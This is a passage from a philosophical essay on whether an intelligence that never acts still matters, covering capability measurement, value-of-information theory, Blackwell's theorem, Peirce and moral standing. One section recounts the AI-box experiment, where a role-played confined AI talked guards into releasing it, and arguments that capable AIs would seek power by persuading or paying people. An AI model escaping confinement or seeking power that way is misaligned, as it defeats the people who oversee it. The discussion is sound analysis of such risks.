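The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin do this in *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024). Roughly, they hold that a model is capable of something if it would reliably succeed at it if it tried. The word "reliably" excludes lucky successes. A program that turns $100,000 into $1 million with one bet isn't capable of doing so in this sense, because it would usually fail. The condition "if it tried" means that the coin player counts as capable, because she would win most rounds if she aimed to.

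It is much less clear what it means for a language model to try than for a person. Harding and Sharadin put the word "try" in quotation marks and spend much of their paper making it precise. If a model is trained to continue text and a question looks like part of a careless pupil's homework, the most likely continuation may be a wrong answer, so a model that gives one has continued the text well. The model might solve the same problem if the question looked like part of a textbook, so the wrong answer is poor evidence that it can't do the sum.

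Bruiger is suspicious of such talk about inner capacities. He notes that "intelligence" can refer to observed behaviour or to a capacity inferred from it, and that the inferred capacity may explain nothing. Molière mocked this kind of empty explanation with a sleeping potion said to work because of its "dormitive principle".

This criticism applies to someone who infers a capacity from a test score and then uses that capacity to explain the same score. But Harding and Sharadin's claim goes beyond the behaviour already observed. To test the claim that the coin player would win whenever she tried, an experimenter can offer her a prize she seems to want and see whether she changes her guess. If she keeps guessing one head, that counts against the claim, although she may still not care about the prize.

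Tom Everitt and colleagues tried to measure the difference between ability and performance in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025). They asked how far a model uses its abilities towards a given goal. They tested the model on the parts of a task separately and used the results to estimate how well it would do on the whole task if it made full use of those abilities. Then they compared this estimate with its actual performance.

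For example, suppose a model has to pick the tallest of five blocks, using a ruler that gives slightly different readings each time. Separate tests show that it can take several readings and average them, which would let it pick the right block 90% of the time. Choosing at random would succeed 20% of the time. If the model takes only one reading of each block and succeeds 62% of the time, it gains 42 of a possible 70 percentage points over chance. One could say it has made 60% of the improvement its abilities allow.

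Everitt and colleagues tested models on tasks that required gathering information, thinking hard and carrying out plans, and found that most did not make full use of their abilities. How fully a model used its abilities was fairly consistent across tasks and was distinct from how well it performed. Prompts that encouraged the models to try harder made only a moderate difference. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the results are weak evidence of how fully current systems use their abilities, but the method could still apply to them.

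The method is also limited as a test of idle intelligence, because it estimates ability from the model's performance on the smaller tasks. It would miss an ability that the model didn't use there either. If an agent never responded to anything, Everitt and colleagues would have no performance to compare.

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, considers what a system has to do to earn a label such as "artificial general intelligence". According to Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, the framework focuses on capabilities rather than the processes behind them because capabilities are easier to test. Morris and colleagues leave room to include processes later, if researchers come to better understand how these systems work inside.

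Another of their principles is to judge a system's potential and not its deployment. A system that can do the required tasks qualifies whether or not anybody uses it. Otherwise, whether it qualified would depend partly on things like laws and safety concerns. If a company withheld a system because it was dangerous, it would be strange if that made the system less intelligent.

Shane Legg co-wrote the framework. The principle fits the equation that he and Hutter published in 2007, which gives an excellent program a high score even if nobody ever runs it. It fits less well with the passage where they set idle intelligence aside and said that the kind of intelligence that interested them "comes into effect" when an agent actively pursues an objective. A locked-away system may pursue no objective between tests, though somebody still has to test it before it can receive a level under the framework.

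## Does an intelligence with no consequences matter?

A company can lock an intelligent system away without making it less intelligent, but the system may no longer matter. "Matter" can mean that the system is useful to someone, that science has a reason to discuss it, or that some ways of treating it would be wrong. Legg and Hutter were thinking mainly of usefulness when they set idle intelligence aside for having no practical consequence. A system that is useful to no one could still matter in the other two senses.

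### What is a forecast worth?

Suppose there is a 40% chance of rain. A woman with an umbrella gives a day on which she carries it 8 points in any weather, because it keeps her dry but is a nuisance. A day without it gets 10 points if it stays dry and 0 if it rains. Leaving the umbrella at home is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 points on average, so she carries it and gets 8. If a perfect forecaster told her the weather each morning, she would carry it only on wet days, and her average would rise to

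$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 8 = 9.2$$

The forecast is therefore worth 1.2 points a day to her. Her neighbour has no umbrella, so he averages 6 points with or without the forecast, and it is worth nothing to him.

A forecast can even do harm. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms imagines a "compulsive loser" who draws the right conclusion from the evidence and then picks the worst available action. For example, he would carry an umbrella on dry days and leave it at home on wet ones.

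| Who hears the forecast | Average without it | Average with it | Value of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has an umbrella and chooses well | 8 | 9.2 | +1.2 |
| Has no umbrella | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Has an umbrella and chooses badly | 6 | 4.8 | −1.2 |

The forecaster is equally good in all three rows. The value of a forecast depends on what the listener can do and what they actually do, so that value is a poor measure of the forecaster's intelligence.

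The engineer Ronald Howard developed this way of valuing information in a 1966 paper, which Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. He was dissatisfied with Claude Shannon's theory of information, which measures a message only by its probability. If losing all your money on the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally likely, Shannon's theory assigns the same amount of information to news of either. Howard wanted a measure that also accounted for the consequences of each event.

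In his main example, a company bids for a contract without knowing what the work will cost or what its rivals will bid. The cost could be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid anywhere from 0 to 2, with every value equally likely. The company's best bid is 1.25, which gives an expected profit of about 0.28. Learning its own cost before bidding would add only about 0.01 to that profit, whereas learning the lowest rival bid would add about 0.28. Knowing the rival bid is worth 27 times as much, although its range is only twice as wide, because the company can use it to bid just below its rivals whenever the contract looks profitable.

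Howard's calculation also shows the most anyone should give up for a forecast. The woman with the umbrella should give up no more than 1.2 points for any forecast of today's rain, because even a perfect one adds no more than that.

### Why free information doesn't hurt

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected result of a rational choice. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence when one based on less evidence is also correct, relative to that evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces similar arguments to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson in 1931. In one of Hosiasson's examples, a photographer has to decide whether to travel to a country town on Sunday, knowing that he can take his pictures only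 if the weather is fine.

Good's proof compares making one choice for every possible result with making a separate choice for each. Let $f(j,k)$ be what action j contributes to the average when the information turns out to be k. Then

$$\sum_k \max_j f(j,k) \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k f(j,k)$$

Carrying the umbrella gives the woman 4.8 points from dry days and 3.2 from wet ones, while leaving it at home gives her 6 and 0. Without the forecast, she has to make the same choice every day, so the best she can do is 8. With it, she can leave the umbrella at home on dry days and carry it on wet ones, which gives her 6 plus 3.2, or 9.2. Choosing separately for each kind of weather can't lower her best score, because she can still make the same choice every day.

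The two sides are equal if she is already certain what she will hear, or if nothing she could hear would change her choice. Nothing the neighbour could hear would change his choice, because he has only one option.

Skyrms points out that the proof assumes that the person expects to reason and choose sensibly, unlike the compulsive loser, and that finding out doesn't change the facts. The second assumption fails in an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry but lights it to check, which uses it up. Published forecasts of bank runs violate the same assumption.

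### How can we rank forecasters who decide nothing?

The value of an imperfect forecast depends on the decision too. Suppose a forecaster is right 70% of the time, on wet and dry days alike. When she predicts a dry day, the chance of rain falls from 40% to about 22%. The woman would leave her umbrella at home only if the chance were below 20%, so this forecaster is worth nothing to her. Someone with a heavier umbrella, who rates a day of carrying it at only 7 points, would leave it at home whenever the forecast was dry and gain 0.42 points a day.

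*Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) studies a way to rank forecasters, and other sources of information, without first choosing a decision. One source is more informative than another if, in every possible decision, a person could achieve with the first anything they could achieve with the second.

The following example uses numbers from QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments*. Suppose Ann looks at the sky each morning and calls rain likely, uncertain or unlikely. On wet days, she gives these answers 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. On dry days, the percentages are reversed. Bob repeats whatever Ann says, except that when she is uncertain, he tosses a coin to choose between "likely" and "unlikely". He therefore calls rain likely on 75% of wet days and 25% of dry ones.

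Nobody has a reason to prefer Bob's forecasts to Ann's, because anyone who wanted his could listen to Ann and toss the coin themselves. Someone who hears only Bob can't tell which answers came from the coin. The woman with the light umbrella averages 8.4 points with Ann's forecasts and 8.1 with Bob's.

Blackwell's theorem states that if every decision-maker does at least as well with Ann's forecasts as with Bob's, then some random process can turn Ann's forecasts into forecasts with the same accuracy as Bob's, even if Bob has never met her. In 1951 Blackwell proved this half of the theorem only for two possible states of the world, such as wet and dry. Other mathematicians extended it to more states, and in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), Blackwell gave a new proof that also covers sources with infinitely many possible outputs.

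So one forecaster can be better than another for every decision without making any decisions herself. We can compare them by checking whether one set of forecasts is a blurred copy of the other, without mentioning decisions. This weakens the idea that intelligence has to be defined by success at goals. Two Weather Watchers who never act could differ in this way, and a scientist who decoded their expectations and compared them with the weather could find out which was better informed.

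However, two forecasters often can't be ranked this way. Suppose one identifies half of all dry days with certainty and otherwise says nothing, and the other does the same for wet days. With the light umbrella, the woman averages 8.6 points with the first forecaster and 8 with the second. With an umbrella so heavy that carrying it scores only 5 points, she averages 6.5 with the first and 7 with the second. Neither forecaster is better for everyone, so ranking them would require deciding whether people with light or heavy umbrellas matter more. Legg and Hutter face the same problem when they choose how much weight to give each environment.

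Blackwell's ranking also measures information, which isn't quite the same as intelligence. Ann works out her forecast from clouds that anyone can see. In Blackwell's sense, the clouds are at least as informative as her forecast, because someone who could do her reasoning could produce the forecast from them. But most people can't do her reasoning, so they listen to her. Howard and Matheson's collection includes a paper that assigns a value to further calculation as well as further data. Skyrms shows that Good's result can also cover a person who thinks without making a new observation, provided she expects the change in her opinions to be genuine learning.

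Usefulness doesn't prove intelligence. Dominitz and Manski observe that a calculator does sums faster and more accurately than people but isn't more intelligent, because it is "just a device used by humans".

### Idle today, useful tomorrow

The forecast is worthless to the neighbour only while he has no umbrella. Suppose a friend lends him one as good as the woman's on one day in four. The forecast is worth 1.2 points on those days and nothing on the others, or 0.3 points a day on average. He therefore has a reason to keep listening to the forecasts even though they usually don't help him.

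An unused capacity is valuable in the same way. A company that stores a powerful program may run it later, or someone may steal it and run it. Somebody could also copy it onto a million computers, each helping with a different decision, or give it a new goal. These possibilities can also make the program dangerous, so people may have good reason to guard or delete it even if it has never done anything, just as they have reason to guard or destroy a vial of smallpox in a freezer.

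In practice, then, most idle intelligence does matter. The exception is an intelligence that is permanently sealed, so that none of its conclusions can ever reach anyone who might use them. Calling the seal permanent also means predicting that the people outside will never change their minds or make a mistake that lets something out. The more the intelligence could do if it got out, the more it matters whether that prediction is right.

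A permanently sealed intelligence is useless in the strict sense of Good's theorem. The people outside hear the same thing whatever it concludes, so its conclusions can't change their choices. Their belief about the intelligence could still influence them, just as a family may avoid spending money they think is in a safe, even if the safe is empty. But that belief would have the same effect if the machine were broken.

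### Capability and power

Even an intelligence that isn't sealed may be able to do very little. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish a system's capability from its power, which is its ability to change its environment. They think power is what matters for the risks from AI. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but better knowledge, tools and institutions give them far more control over their surroundings. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that societies can let AI systems become more capable and still limit their power, for example by restricting what they can access and keeping people in charge of important decisions.

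Intelligence and power are clearly distinct, since an unintelligent person with the password to a huge bank account has a lot of power. The distinction also helps explain why idle intelligence seems not to matter. People usually fear or hope that an intelligence will change the world, and capability alone doesn't do that.

People who expect intelligence to gain power reply that power helps with almost any goal, so a capable system with a goal has a reason to seek it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a sufficiently intelligent AI wouldn't need a body or an official position, because it could earn money online and persuade or pay people to act for it. In 2002 Yudkowsky tried to show that a confined AI could talk its way out through text alone. He played the AI, and volunteers played guards who had resolved not to release it. The first two let him out. This is weak evidence, because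 he never published the conversations and the guards had little to lose in a game, but it does suggest that people may be too confident in their ability to say no.

The reply is strong when a system has both a goal and a way to affect people, because any limit on its power then has to withstand whatever workarounds the system can find. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that defenders will have capable tools too, and that nobody has to rely on a single safeguard. The disagreement is about how well such limits will hold, and no definition of intelligence can settle that.

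Without a goal, the system has no reason of its own to seek power, although its owner might. It also has no means of gaining power if it cannot affect anyone. So the reply shows that capability often matters because of what it may lead to, but it doesn't show that an intelligence sealed off from the world has practical importance.

### Does "unobservable" mean "meaningless"?

When Legg and Hutter complain that idle intelligence is unobservable, they could mean that science would have nothing to measure, or that calling an idle agent intelligent would be meaningless.

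The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce gave the best-known argument for the stronger view. In 1878 he proposed a rule, later called the pragmatic maxim, that we make an idea clear by asking what effects we think its object has, counting only effects that could conceivably bear on practice. Our idea of those effects is our whole idea of the object. Peirce used this rule against the Catholic doctrine that consecrated wine becomes blood while keeping all the perceptible properties of wine. He thought it was senseless to say that something was really blood if nothing perceptible could ever distinguish it from wine.

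An intelligence with no actual effects is still a meaningful idea under the maxim, which refers to effects that something could *conceivably* have. Idle intelligence has many of those. If someone offered the silent chess analyst a large prize to play, she would win, whereas her equally silent neighbour, who doesn't know the rules, would lose.

Peirce imagined a diamond that forms inside soft cotton and burns up before anything presses on it, and he asked whether it was really hard. In 1878 he answered that this was only a matter of how we choose to speak. By 1905 he thought that answer was a mistake. He now held that the diamond was hard because it *would* have resisted scratching, and that such facts about what would happen are real even if nobody ever tests them. By this later standard, an intelligence that never acts can be as real as the diamond's hardness.

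The logical positivists, who wanted to exclude from science any statement that nobody could verify, faced a similar problem. In 1936 Ayer discussed the claim that there are mountains on the far side of the moon. Nobody could check it at the time, but he considered it meaningful because one could say what observations would settle it. In 1959 a Soviet probe photographed the far side, which let people test the claim but didn't change its meaning.

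Some claims can never be tested. Suppose a computer finds a winning chess move, and a fire destroys it before anyone reads the result. If the heat and ash preserve no trace of the move, nobody can ever learn what it was. Yet the claim that the computer found a winning move still means what it would have meant if someone had read the screen before the fire, since it would be strange for a fire to change what a sentence means.

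People can also have scientific reasons to believe in things nobody will ever observe. Cosmologists think there are galaxies so distant that their light will never reach us, because the theory that best explains the galaxies we can see implies more beyond them. The same kind of reasoning applies to a sealed machine. If engineers test a program thoroughly and then seal an exact copy of it inside a working computer, they have excellent evidence of what the copy can do, even though nobody can test the copy itself.

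The case is weaker for a supposed intelligence that makes no difference to anything, including the system's own workings. Suppose somebody claims that, of two machines with identical parts and programs, one is intelligent and the other isn't. No examination could support this claim, even in principle, so Peirce's objection to transubstantiation applies to it. The claim is very different from saying that an analyst can find good moves but never plays them.

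The scientific version of the relevance claim is therefore true mainly as advice about which systems a laboratory with limited time should study.

### Can a mind that affects nothing be wronged?

Many philosophers think a being matters morally if it can feel. In 1789 Jeremy Bentham wrote that the question to ask about animals was not whether they could reason or talk, but "Can they suffer?" On this view, a being that can feel matters even if it can't affect anything. A Weather Watcher who hates hail suffers when it falls on her, and she is easier to harm because she can't run, complain or do anything else about it.

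A medical example suggests that an experience can matter even if it has almost no consequences. In rare cases, a patient wakes during surgery and feels the surgeon cutting, but can't move because of a muscle relaxant. Suppose a drug then erases her memory of it, and the episode has no effect on her health or behaviour. Her pain would have had almost no consequences, but it would still have been terrible while it lasted. It would be very wrong for a surgeon who knew she was awake to carry on because nobody would find out.

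Some thinkers have held that all conscious experience lacks consequences. The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley argued in 1874 that consciousness accompanies the workings of the body without affecting them, as a steam whistle accompanies a locomotive without helping to move it. One serious objection is that if pain has no effects, it isn't what makes people say they are in pain. But even someone who accepted Huxley's view would have no reason to stop using anaesthetics, because pain would still be bad for the person who felt it.

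If moral standing depends on feeling, intelligence alone doesn't give a being any, whether or not it has consequences. A machine that proved great theorems and felt nothing could matter enormously to people, but nobody could harm it. A sealed mind with very little intelligence would matter a lot if it were in great pain. Intelligence could make some harms worse, since a being that understands its situation may dread the future, but it could also help the being find comfort.

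The philosopher David Chalmers disputes part of this. He imagines "Vulcans", who are conscious and may think deeply but feel neither pleasure nor suffering. He argues that it would be monstrous to kill one for a trivial convenience. If he is right, a conscious analyst without pleasure or suffering could still have moral standing. His argument requires the analyst to be conscious, but not to affect the outside world.

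Other philosophers base moral standing on agency. Immanuel Kant held that people deserve respect because they can set ends for themselves and act for reasons. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues treat consciousness and robust agency as two possible routes to moral standing, and consider whether agency might be enough without consciousness. If agency is necessary for moral standing, a predictor with no ends of its own has none, however accurate it is.

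Even this view doesn't require consequences. Kant wrote in 1785 that if bad luck left a good will unable to achieve anything, it would still shine like a jewel, with its full worth in itself. But he added that the person has to make every effort within her power, not merely wish. A paralysed woman who tries with all her strength to warn a child about a car meets this condition, although no sound comes out. A Weather Watcher who only hopes that a storm will miss the village may not meet it, because she has no disposition to try anything. She might meet it if she directs her own thinking for reasons, since that is arguably something she does.

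The two views disagree about the Weather Watcher because on one, whether she matters depends on whether she can feel, and on the other, it depends on whether she has a will. Neither view makes it depend on her effect on the world, so it would be a mistake to infer from her lack of influence that she doesn't matter.

An intelligence could also have value even if it cannot be wronged. Skyrms begins his paper by allowing that knowledge may be an end in itself, before turning to its use in decisions. Someone who believes this could think that a world where one silent creature understands the weather is slightly better than a world where nobody does. Others will see no value in understanding if nobody enjoys or uses it. It is hard to find an argument that would persuade either side, because any benefit of the understanding would be a consequence.

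If a mind can't share its conclusions with anyone, but people can still hurt it or make its life better, they have reasons to act even though it does nothing for them. If nothing outside can affect it either, people can no longer help or harm it. But its makers could choose its conditions before they isolated it, and if it can suffer, that choice matters because it may determine everything the mind ever experiences.
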